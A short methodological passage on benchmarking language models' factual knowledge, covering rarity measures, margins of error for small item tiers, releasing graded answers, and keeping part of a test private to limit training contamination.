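The gap in accuracy between common and rare facts is 47 points when rarity is measured by passages and 24 points when it is measured by page views. Both measures show that the model does worse on rare facts, but a gap found with one measure can't be compared directly with a gap found with the other. If one model had the smaller gap by passages and another had the smaller gap by page views, the evaluator could look at the items that the two measures classify differently, such as obscure facts about famous people.

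The number of items limits how small a difference between groups a report can detect. With 400 items, an accuracy of 41% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Each original tier in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* has 200 items, which gives a score near 50% a margin of about 7 points, so a difference of 2 or 3 points between two models in a single tier could easily be due to chance.

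The most useful addition is the full set of graded answers, with each item's value on every measure, so that other people can apply a different penalty, remove a faulty question or sort the items by a better count. Sturb and LawrenceC could recheck the size estimates quickly because Li had released the questions and code. Future models may be trained on published questions, but an evaluator can keep part of the test private, as the designers of the FACTS leaderboard do.
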